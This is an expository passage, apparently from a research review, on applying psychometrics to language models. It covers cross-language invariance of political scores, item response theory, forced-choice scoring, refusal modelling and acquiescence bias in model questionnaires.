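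Some of this gap would probably appear even if the questionnaire worked for models. Repeated runs of one model are more like one person's answers on different days than answers from different people. Schmiedek and colleagues found that these two kinds of variation have different structures in humans too. The persona results have a similar weakness. One persona is a vegan who practises yoga, meditates and works in marketing, which gives the model little basis for deciding how tidy or anxious to be.

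By contrast, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of the five factors in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. None of these studies tested recent models, so they can't settle whether current ones reproduce the human factor structure.

A model could have a stable core of preferences even if questionnaires don't measure the same thing across languages and personas. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' test responses with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the responses fully met none of them. These failures show that a model's "extraversion" score may not mean what it means for a person. They don't show that the model's preferences are unstable, because a model could hold the same preferences in every language and persona even if those preferences look nothing like the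 Big Five.

### The same model in another language

The most detailed study of political questionnaires across languages is *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026). They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, four times each. The test scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

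Among the five models, four or five of the ten possible pairs changed order on each axis when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these pairs were almost tied, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.06 apart on the English social axis. To check whether the official translations caused the shifts, the team repeated the test with machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that were robust, meaning they didn't depend on a few particular statements, 12 stayed robust and kept their direction. Three or four pairs on each axis changed order under both translations.

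The models' positions changed much less than their rankings did. All five models were left of centre in every language, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were on the libertarian side. Switching from English to Spanish moved a model by an average of 0.8 points on the economic axis, about a tenth of the observed range. But two models in English were on average only 0.6 points apart, so a modest shift can reverse their order. The reversals are therefore a problem for ranking models by ideology, but they are much weaker evidence that any one model's views are unstable.

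Levy Yeyati and colleagues state that they did not fit a latent-variable test of invariance, and their data show why it would have been difficult. The correlation between the economic and social scores was 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. This apparent change in structure comes from a single old model, GPT-3.5, which was far from the other models in both Spanish and French. Without it, the average positions of the remaining four models correlate at about −0.76 in Spanish and 0.05 in French.

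Wording mattered about as much as language. The team also reworded the statements by translating them into German and back. For four of the five models, the new English version moved the economic score by 0.9 to 2.5 points, more than the average effect of switching to Spanish. The team ran the two English versions in separate sessions, so wording may not account for all the difference. GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points to the right in Spanish disappeared when the team used reworded statements in both languages.

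The effect of language also depended on the persona. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust shift between any two languages when it answered as itself, but it did when it answered as four of five Argentine political characters, such as a Peronist or a libertarian. An invariance result for the Assistant may therefore not hold for the characters it plays.

Two larger studies also found that models' answers vary with language. *Navigating the political compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and varied the nationality that the prompt assigned. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, a model's positions were spread about two and a half times as widely across languages as across nationalities. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models in 14 languages, using the official translations and 11 wordings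 of the prompt around each statement, and found significant differences between languages.

In both studies, smaller models were more stable across languages. This may not mean their preferences are more consistent, because a weak model that agrees with almost everything will score the same in every language.

### Evidence for shared opinions

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found no significant overall difference between the political opinions six models expressed in English and those they expressed in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The study used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. It tested 15 models for consistency when the wording changed and kept the six that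 passed at least half of the checks.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence on its own, because opposite shifts on different statements can cancel in an average. The screening also favours stability. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a similar choice in survey research. Researchers can drop countries where the questionnaire fits badly before testing invariance, or they can test all the countries together. If they drop some, the result applies only to those that remain.

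Weeber and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because it tests whether opinions in different languages are connected or match only by coincidence. They trained two models towards more left-wing or right-wing views using only English material from party manifestos. The training rewarded agreement with some statements and disagreement with others, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything. Opinions then moved almost equally in all five languages.

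This is the kind of intervention we need, according to Harshman's argument about causes. If the models held separate opinions in each language, training in English should have changed only the English ones. The result suggests that the opinions have a shared source, at least for closely related European languages and in these two models. We can't tell from it whether the same would happen in Chinese or Arabic, or whether a persona's opinions would also change.

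In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires about personality and morality, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Models scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity in Chinese, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. The sizes of these changes varied between models, so applying the same correction to every model would not make the scores comparable across languages. Even so, each model's overall profile remained recognisable in both languages.

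The models also left different questions unanswered in each language. Even after retrying, Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 17% of items in English and 9% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 34% and 6%. A trait score averages whichever items the model answered, so Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores for the same trait may be based on different questions. Missing answers were most common for items that require self-description, such as those about extraversion and emotional stability, and rare for items about dominance or cruelty.

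Didenko and colleagues found more agreement between English and Russian. They gave 11 models scenarios with two defensible options and recorded how often each model chose the one that reflected a particular cultural value. The ranking of the models was stable across languages, topics, roles and temperatures, although scores could move by more than 20% of the scale. We would expect this pattern if a change of context shifts most models in the same direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no such common shift, which helps explain why their rankings changed.

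### Does invariance have to be strict?

Under Meredith's definition, noisier responses in one group are enough for a questionnaire to fail invariance. GPT-3.5 may be an example, since the variance of its economic score from run to run was 0.08 in English and 0.76 in French. Researchers disagree about how much this kind of failure matters. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* treats groups as comparable once they pass the scalar step, while Cipriani and colleagues require the strict step before comparing observed scores. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues call invariance in Meredith's full sense necessary for valid comparisons between populations, though they acknowledge that weaker forms exist.

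In the linear model, the average rating from respondents at position $\xi$ is $\alpha_i + \lambda_i\xi$. This doesn't contain the residual variance, so extra noise can't create a difference in average scores by itself. It does weaken correlations and change how many respondents pass a cut-off. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 and the cut-off is 3, about 16% of respondents pass when the standard deviation is 0.5, but 31% when it is 1.

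A preference core requires the same content and direction in every context, but not the same amount of noise, so strict invariance seems too demanding a condition for finding one. Defenders of the strict standard can still give a good reason to investigate unequal residuals. Besides noise, a residual includes stable influences on a single item, such as a translator's word choice or a topic the model has learned to avoid in one language. If the spread of those influences differs between groups, their average may differ too, which would bias the comparison.

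Many researchers accept *approximate invariance*. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compared public support for military AI in nine countries. With one factor, the scalar step lowered the CFI by 0.015, which the study counted as a failure. With separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses, the CFI fell by 0.009, which the study described as approximate invariance and a reason for caution. Drops of 0.009 and 0.011 fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.01 cutoff, but the difference between them is hardly meaningful, so reporting the size of the drop is more useful than reporting a pass or fail.

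Another compromise is *partial invariance*, in which the analyst lets a few parameters differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) did this with the links between traits, rather than with loadings or intercepts, in samples from the United States and Türkiye. Constraining all ten links to be equal gave a chi-squared of 85.7 on 26 degrees of freedom. Letting the two most dissimilar links differ reduced it to 59.4 on 24.

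Levy Yeyati and colleagues similarly checked individual statements for changes of meaning in the official Spanish translation, and flagged ten of the 62 before seeing any answers. Those ten accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Removing them did not reverse any of the robust shifts between English and Spanish, so faulty translation of a few items is not the main explanation. Analysis of *differential item functioning* tests individual items more formally.

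Partial invariance still rests on an assumption that we can't check from the data. Write $\kappa$ for a group's average position on the trait, so that its average rating on item $i$ is $\alpha_i + \lambda_i\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ by $c$ and lowering every intercept $\alpha_i$ by $\lambda_i c$ leaves all the average ratings unchanged. Suppose ten items have loadings $\lambda_i$ of 1, and that in French a model's ratings fall by 0.5 on two of them and stay the same on the other eight. The two items may be harder to agree with in French. Or the model's position may have fallen by 0.5, and the other eight items may be easier to agree with in French, which would offset the fall.

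Analysts normally choose the first explanation because it requires fewer items to change. This is reasonable when the likely cause is a clumsy translation, which affects one item at a time. It is less safe for language models, because training can change how a model answers a whole class of statements in one language. If most of the items belong to that class, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the few unaffected items are the ones that changed.

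## What do item response models add?

The linear factor model treats ratings as points on an unbounded, evenly spaced scale, so it can predict 5.6 on a five-point scale and counts a move from 4 to 5 as equal to a move from 2 to 3. It fits yes-or-no answers even less well, because a straight line eventually predicts probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed largely for educational tests, replaces the line with a model of how the probability of each answer depends on a position on a trait.

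For answers with two possible values, the usual choice is the *two-parameter logistic model*. If respondent $p$ has position $\theta_p$ on the trait, the probability of endorsing item $i$ is

$$P(x_{pi}=1) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_p - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The *threshold* $b_i$, which ability tests call difficulty, is the position at which endorsing the item is as likely as not. The *discrimination* $a_i$ is the steepness of the curve at that point, and it does the job of a loading. Suppose the trait is reluctance to help with harmful requests, and "endorsing" an item means declining it. With invented parameters, three respondents would decline at these rates:

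| Request | $a$ | $b$ | $\theta=-1$ | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter | 2 | 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Insulting limerick | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Plan to poison a reservoir | 2 | −2 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The letter separates the respondents well and the limerick barely does, so a respondent who declines only the letter gets a higher estimate of $\theta$ than one who declines only the limerick, although each declined one request. As with utilities, the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so analysts often set the respondents' mean to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

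### Answers on a rating scale

The *graded response model*, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, extends this to ordered answers. For each answer $k$ above the lowest, it gives the probability of answering $k$ or higher:

$$P(Y \ge k) = \sigma(a\theta - \kappa_{k-1})$$

The thresholds $\kappa$ must increase from one answer to the next, and subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each answer. Take a four-point agreement scale with $a = 2$ and thresholds of −2, 0 and 3:

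| Position | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% | 45% | 5% | 2.43 |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 61% | 27% | 3.13 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 25% | 73% | 3.71 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 3.95 |

Moving from 0 to 1 on the latent scale raises the average rating by 0.70, but moving from 2 to 3 raises it by only 0.24. A persona prompt that shifts every respondent equally on the latent scale would therefore look about three times as strong in the middle of the scale as near the top. An analyst who averages raw ratings could easily mistake this gap for a real difference between contexts.

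The *generalised partial credit model* compares neighbouring answers instead:

$$P(Y = k+1 \mid Y = k \text{ or } k+1) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_k)\big)$$

Here $b_k$ is the position on the trait at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely, and these values can be in any order. Suppose the answers are "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", with $a = 1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = -1$. A respondent at 0 then chooses "neutral" 16% of the time and each of the others 42% of the time. No position on the trait makes "neutral" the most likely answer. This flexibility is useful when the respondents are language models, which may not treat a middle option as halfway between agreement and disagreement.

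### Which items change between contexts?

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if respondents in different groups answer it differently even when they have the same position on the trait. In the two-parameter model, this means the item's threshold or discrimination differs between groups. The usual tests of measurement invariance check whether a whole questionnaire works the same way across groups, whereas a DIF analysis identifies the items that work differently.

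Comparing raw answers is not enough to tell whether a shift comes from the items or from a change in the respondents' positions that affects every item. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, found that changing the questionnaire's language moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points for running it again. Shao and colleagues compared each item's Chinese and English answers in a similar way, and they say this is not a conventional differential item functioning (DIF) analysis because it does not adjust for a latent trait.

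Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, made that adjustment for two translated benchmarks, using just over 100 language models as respondents:

1. Estimate each item's threshold separately in each language, assuming equal discriminations.
2. Take the quarter of the items whose thresholds keep the most stable rank across languages as *anchors*. Use them to put each language on the same scale as English.
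3. For every other item, calculate the shift in threshold that remains. Test whether it is larger than its standard error can explain, and correct for the number of tests.

Suppose that thresholds in French are 0.4 higher than in English for the anchor items and 1.6 higher for one other item. That item's own shift is the difference, 1.2. This shift alone would lower a respondent's chance of endorsing the item from 50% in English to 23% in French.

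The share of tested items that shifted significantly relative to English averaged 48.3% on school-level maths problems and 31.8% on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where Swahili had the highest rate, at 69%. Discriminations were much less stable than thresholds. On a measure of agreement across languages that runs from 0 to 1, thresholds for the maths problems scored about 0.54 in the one-parameter model, and discriminations scored 0.19 in the two-parameter model.

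These results concern ability, so the percentages don't apply to preferences. But thresholds were more stable in scientific subjects than in other subjects, and statements about values probably have more in common with the humanities than with arithmetic.

The same procedure would work for personas. If many language models answered both as the Assistant and as a cruel character, the anchor items would show how far playing the character moves the models along the trait in general. The flagged items would be exceptions, such as a type of harm that the cruel character still avoids. As with partial invariance, this assumes that the persona hasn't changed most items in the same way.

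### Why counting choices fails

Forced-choice questions need a different response model. Suppose a personality test has 30 pairs of statements, with each statement in a pair representing a different trait, and a trait gets one point each time its statement is chosen. Every respondent's scores then add up to 30, so scoring higher on one trait means scoring lower on at least one other. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*.

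Suppose one persona has positions of 2 on kindness and 1 on orderliness, and another has positions of 0 and −1. If the statements discriminate equally, both personas prefer the kindness statement with the same probability, because the gap between their two positions is 1. Counting choices therefore gives them the same scores, although the first persona is two units higher on both traits. Because the scores have a fixed total, they also correlate negatively on average, and with five traits of equal variance the average correlation must be −0.25. A factor analysis of such counts could never find a component that raises all five.

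*Thurstonian item response theory* models the choices directly. It keeps the idea that each option has a utility, and adds that the utility depends on the respondent's traits. If statement $j$ measures trait $t(j)$, its average utility for respondent $p$ is

$$\mu_{pj} = a_j\,\theta_{p,t(j)}$$

with a negative $a_j$ for reverse-keyed statements. For a graded comparison of a left statement $L$ and a right statement $R$, on a scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", the model is

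$$P(Y \ge k) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_{pR}-\mu_{pL}}{\sqrt{2}} - \kappa_{k-1}\right)$$

Mixed keying allows this model to recover absolute positions. When "Carry out my plans" is paired with "Respect others", the choice depends on the difference between orderliness and kindness. If it is paired instead with "Have a sharp tongue", which counts against kindness, the choice depends on their sum. The sum and the difference together determine both traits. Unequal discriminations also provide some information about absolute positions, though usually less.

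### Fifty personas asked to make a good impression

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues gave six language models a forced-choice personality test. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) later combined this format with Thurstonian scoring and tested whether it resists deliberate distortion.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as each of 50 generated personas with known positions on the Big Five traits. Each persona was described in five sentences with terms such as "very" or "a bit". There were two sets of instructions, one to answer honestly and the other to give "a really good impression".

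The questionnaire had 60 statements. In one format, the models rated each statement on a seven-point scale. In the other, they compared the statements in 30 pairs, each matched to be about equally flattering. The matching used social desirability ratings from 1 to 9 that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave every statement, and the largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. For example, "Cut others to pieces" was paired with "Dislike myself". On a separate list of 100 adjectives, the two models' desirability ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

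Okada and colleagues scored the ratings with a graded response model and the pairs with a Thurstonian model. They measured distortion as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. By their criteria, distortion up to 0.2 is negligible, distortion up to 0.5 calls for caution, and anything larger makes the scores unsuitable for use.

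With ratings, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the flattering direction in all nine models, and the overall effect was above 0.5 in most models. With matched pairs, the effect shrank in every model, typically to below 0.5 and often to near zero on individual traits. Under honest instructions, scores from the pairs often tracked the personas' true positions less closely than ratings did, but in most models they still correlated with those positions at 0.50 or more.

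Part of the improvement may arise because the pairs miss some changes in a persona's traits. Twelve of the 30 pairs have mixed keying, but all twelve involve neuroticism, the only trait on which a high score is unflattering. If we reverse it and call it calmness, both statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction. This follows from the matching, since two equally flattering statements will usually both count towards a desirable trait or both count against one. With equal discriminations, a persona's levels of all five desirable traits could then rise by the same amount without changing any of its choices. An instruction to make a good impression produces roughly that kind of change.

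The recovery figures don't rule this out. Okada and colleagues generated the personas with an average correlation of 0.31 among the five desirable traits, so a persona's overall level accounts for about 45% of the variance in its profile. If a test missed this level completely but measured everything else perfectly, its estimates of individual traits would still correlate with the true values at about 0.74. A better check would be to correlate each persona's average estimated score over the five desirable traits with its true average.

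The pairs also provide only 30 answers, compared with 60 ratings, so their scores are noisier. This noise makes the changes vary more across personas, which shrinks the effect size even when the average change is the same. Matched pairs probably do make it harder to exaggerate, but the study doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from more accurate answers.

### Where a core would appear

The respondents in Okada and colleagues' study are personas, so the trait scores describe the characters and not the model's own preferences. The same applies to Cipriani and colleagues' simulated men and women.

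A core would have to be something that all the personas share, so it would not show up in their scores. The analyst sets the average score to zero, which moves any tendency common to every persona into the thresholds. If even the coldest persona agrees with "Respect others", the model represents this as a statement that is easy to agree with. Ordinary PCA also hides a core when it subtracts the average profile.

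Test designers also tend to remove such items. They would probably drop the plan to poison the reservoir because it does little to distinguish respondents. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and removed items that every language model answered the same way, because these provide no information about differences between models. But items that every persona answers the same way are the best candidates for a core across personas. An analyst looking for such a core should therefore report them, and check that the personas include some who would be expected to disagree.

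### Separating opinions from refusals

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used two response models to separate the political positions in a language model's answers from whether it answers at all. They wrote 105 statements about US economic and social policy, which eight experts and peers reviewed. They tested GPT-3.5, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and left-wing and right-wing versions of each that they had trained. Each of the six language models responded to each statement 105 times in free text. Another language model then sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

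A two-parameter model described the refusals, and a generalised partial credit model described the remaining answers. The refusal rates differed enormously:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Left-wing | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Right-wing | 1.7% | 12.6% |

Both original models fell between their left-wing and right-wing versions on the scale for answered statements. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid ideological questions, and that earlier studies overstated their bias by forcing them to answer.

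The evidence for avoidance is strong, at least for these two old models, but the evidence for balance is much weaker. GPT-3.5 answered only about eight statements per run, and those may not be typical. Falling between two versions that the team had deliberately trained in opposite directions is also an easy test to pass. The tool measures bias relative to the models used to calibrate it, a limitation noted in the paper.

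Separating refusals from opinions is still better than forcing an answer, because a refusal doesn't have to count as a moderate opinion. But the tendency to refuse doesn't look like part of a core if we treat the trained versions of GPT-3.5 as personas, because it nearly disappeared in both, regardless of the direction of training.

### One trait or several?

A one-dimensional response model gives each respondent a single score even when the answers depend on more than one trait, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that this can mislead. They fitted two-parameter response models to answers from up to 192 language models on benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness, which are closer to preferences than maths problems are. When they factor-analysed the benchmark scores of the 134 language models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly (RMSEA = 0.32), while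 three factors explained 77% and fitted well.

A single "safety" score fails because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to either tendency. All three factors describe differences between models, so the 77% does not estimate the stable core of any one model's preferences.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use tests of ability to illustrate two simpler checks. One is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of the item correlations to the next largest. The other is the standardised root mean square residual, roughly the typical size of the correlations that one factor leaves unexplained. For high-school psychology, the ratio was 12.7 and the residual 0.07, so one dimension seems a reasonable approximation. For abstract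 algebra, the ratio was 1.7 and the residual 0.19, so a single score is hard to justify.

Multidimensional item response models reintroduce the rotation problem. Okada and colleagues avoid it by using research on people to assign each statement to one trait in advance, which fixes the axes by assumption.

### Dependent answers and too few respondents

These models usually also assume *local independence*, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines as independence between responses to different items once we know the respondent's position. Paraphrased items violate this assumption. Each item provides information equal to $a^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of endorsing it, and the standard error of a respondent's position is about one over the square root of the total information. Under local independence, twenty-five items with $a = 2$ and $P = 0.5$ give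 a standard error of 0.20. If they are really five questions, each in five near-identical wordings, the true standard error is closer to 0.45.

Repeated runs cause the same problem on the respondents' side. Wachter and colleagues counted 105 runs of each of six models as 630 respondents, to meet a rule of thumb of five respondents per item. If runs of the same model correlate at only 0.5, Kish's design effect is 53, so the 630 rows contain about as much information as 12 independent respondents. Okada and colleagues treated each combination of model, persona and instruction as a separate respondent, although the same 50 personas recur. They suggest a hierarchical model as an improvement.

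Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually have far more items and fewer respondents than the human tests that the standard methods were designed for. The respondents' positions may also form clusters instead of a bell curve. Small samples most obviously harm the discrimination estimates. If an item divides the respondents perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. With seven personas, such a split could easily occur by chance.

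Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by fitting the same items separately in two halves of their sample. On one benchmark, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that even well-estimated parameters depend on who is in the sample. Adding ten cruel personas would move the zero point of the harm scale and change every threshold.

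Using probabilities in place of binary answers can recover some of the lost precision. If a language model gives option A a probability of 0.7, the analyst can enter 0.7 directly instead of recording a single choice. For a predicted probability $\mu$ and an observed probability $q$, Takayama and Shimizu minimise

$$-\big[q\log\mu + (1-q)\log(1-\mu)\big]$$

which is the usual criterion for binary answers when $q$ is 0 or 1. In their simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with binary answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with binary answers.

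But their method assumes that choices and probabilities have the same expected value, which can fail. If a language model gives option A a probability of 0.55 in every comparison and always outputs its most likely answer, it will choose A every time. Its choices then show an absolute preference, although its probabilities show a near-tie. Like repeated runs, probabilities also reduce the noise in each answer without adding respondents.

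## Could the shared factor be a habit of answering?

Suppose ten questionnaire statements concern ten unrelated traits, and some models tend to agree with whatever they read while others tend to disagree. Say that this tendency produces half the variance in each item's ratings, the item's own trait a tenth, and noise the rest. Any two items then correlate at 0.5. The first principal component explains 55% of the variance, and every item loads positively on it. *Cronbach's alpha*, the usual measure of a questionnaire's reliability, is

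$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

for $n$ items with a mean correlation of $\bar r$. Here it comes to 0.91, which most psychologists would call excellent. The factor is strong and reliable, and it has nothing to do with what the statements say.

Psychologists call a tendency to agree regardless of content *acquiescence*. According to *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, it can create correlations between items with unrelated content and so distort a questionnaire's factors. *Position bias*, a tendency to choose the first option or the one labelled "B", can similarly create correlations between unrelated choices. If "B" is the risky option in every lottery, a model that tends to choose "B" will appear to have a consistent preference for risk.

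### Separating the trait from the habit

Meyer and colleagues tested how far such habits explain the apparent personalities of language models. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a set of items measuring one trait. Five instruments came from a 300-item Big Five inventory and 24 from a battery on risk preference, which includes both questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Of the models, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. In the main condition, each model answered every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. The human comparison data came from 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk battery.

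Their analysis relies on mixing forward-keyed items ("I worry about things") with reverse-keyed ones ("I keep my cool"), because a respondent who agrees with everything will agree with both. For respondent $i$ and item $j$, the response is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's position on the trait, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. Apart from noise, a respondent's average ratings of the two kinds of item are

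$$\bar R_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Half the difference between these averages isolates the trait, and half their sum isolates the bias:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar R_f - \bar R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar R_f + \bar R_r}{2} - m$$

If a model averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse items, on a five-point scale, its trait estimate is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4, slightly above the midpoint, and its bias towards agreement is 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8 points. A model that answers "5" to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 2. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item in the inventory.

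The same two averages show whether traits or biases account for most of the differences between respondents. The constant $2m$ doesn't vary, so the covariance of the averages across respondents is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\theta + b,\, -\theta + b) = -\sigma_\theta^2 + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta,b) - \operatorname{Cov}(b,\theta) + \sigma_b^2 = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The two middle terms cancel. A negative covariance therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ more in bias. If trait and bias are also independent, and each average covers enough items for noise to be negligible, both averages have a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2$. Their correlation $\rho$ then gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

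$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Meyer and colleagues found these forward-reverse correlations:

| Trait | Humans | All 56 models | Without the five constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

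For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variance between models and 9% of the variance between people. Across the five traits, its share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Dropping the constant responders lowers the models' share only to about 78–87%.

### Which way do models lean?

Sühr and colleagues had already found that older models often affirmed both an item and its opposite. Their measure of this, "agree bias", is twice $\hat b$. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with about zero for the average human. In Meyer and colleagues' larger panel, some models agreed too much and others too little. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the cause is sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, because it should push every model towards agreement. The habit was also stable within each model, especially across instruments of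 the same type.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes instead that models favour the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, and show no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether they agreed, or disagreed, that a sentence was a definition. These "agree" and "disagree" questions work like forward and reverse items, so a model with no habit would answer "yes" to exactly one of each pair, or 50% of the time overall. But his English counts suggest yes-saying in four of the models, which answered "yes" 60–65% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

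The discrepancy comes from Braun's benchmark. He compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question, but for the "disagree" question, "no" corresponds to the first option.

### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Reverse-scoring makes the trait point in the same direction on every item, but it flips the sign of the bias on the reverse-keyed ones. The covariance between two items is then $\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2$ if they have the same key and $\sigma_\theta^2-\sigma_b^2$ if they have opposite keys.

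Suppose ten items measure one trait, and 10% of each item's variance comes from the trait, 50% from bias and 40% from noise. If all ten are forward-keyed, they correlate at 0.6 and alpha is 0.94. If five are reverse-keyed and the respondents are the same, items with opposite keys correlate at −0.4 after reverse-scoring, the mean correlation falls to 0.04 and alpha falls to 0.32.

Meyer and colleagues use the term *response orthogonality* for the share of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the mean correlation between items were correlated at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in humans. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers looked very reliable, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation between items was close to zero, and one behavioural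 task had an alpha of −0.52.

The pattern held when the team changed the order of the answer scale, the way they extracted answers, or whether the model could see earlier items. The forward-reverse correlations also barely changed when the team used only reverse-keyed items without negation, so a failure to understand negation isn't the whole explanation.

The choice of items can therefore create an apparent personality profile. The model with averages of 4.2 and 3.4 scores 4.2 for neuroticism on forward items alone and 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 on reverse items alone, so it looks anxious on one set and calm on the other. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias. Meyer and colleagues found that the average bias behind such gaps was about five times as large in open-weight models as in the average human profile, and two and a half times as large in proprietary ones. This comparison understates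 the bias of individual people, because opposite biases cancel out in an average profile.

Balanced keying cancels the bias in a questionnaire's average score, but not in a factor analysis of its items. In the ten-item example with five reversed items, the bias is still the largest component and explains 54% of the variance, while the trait explains 14%. Reverse-scoring changes the signs of the loadings but not these percentages. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports a similar problem in people. The questionnaire was fully balanced, but its items fitted a factor model well only after the researchers added a factor for acquiescence.

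A common way to separate a habit of answering from a trait is the random intercept model, which *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* describes. It adds a factor that has the same loading on every item and no correlation with the trait. Without reverse-keyed items, the model can't separate that factor from the trait. So a strong component across many questionnaires, like the one Plisiecki and colleagues found, needs this kind of check before anyone interprets it as a value.

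### Do better models have less bias?

Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly with size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

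I think the headline figure of 81–90% is weak evidence about the best current models. Half the models in the panel have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and ten proprietary models are too few to estimate a separate share reliably. The proprietary models' forward-reverse correlations were also positive, but weaker.

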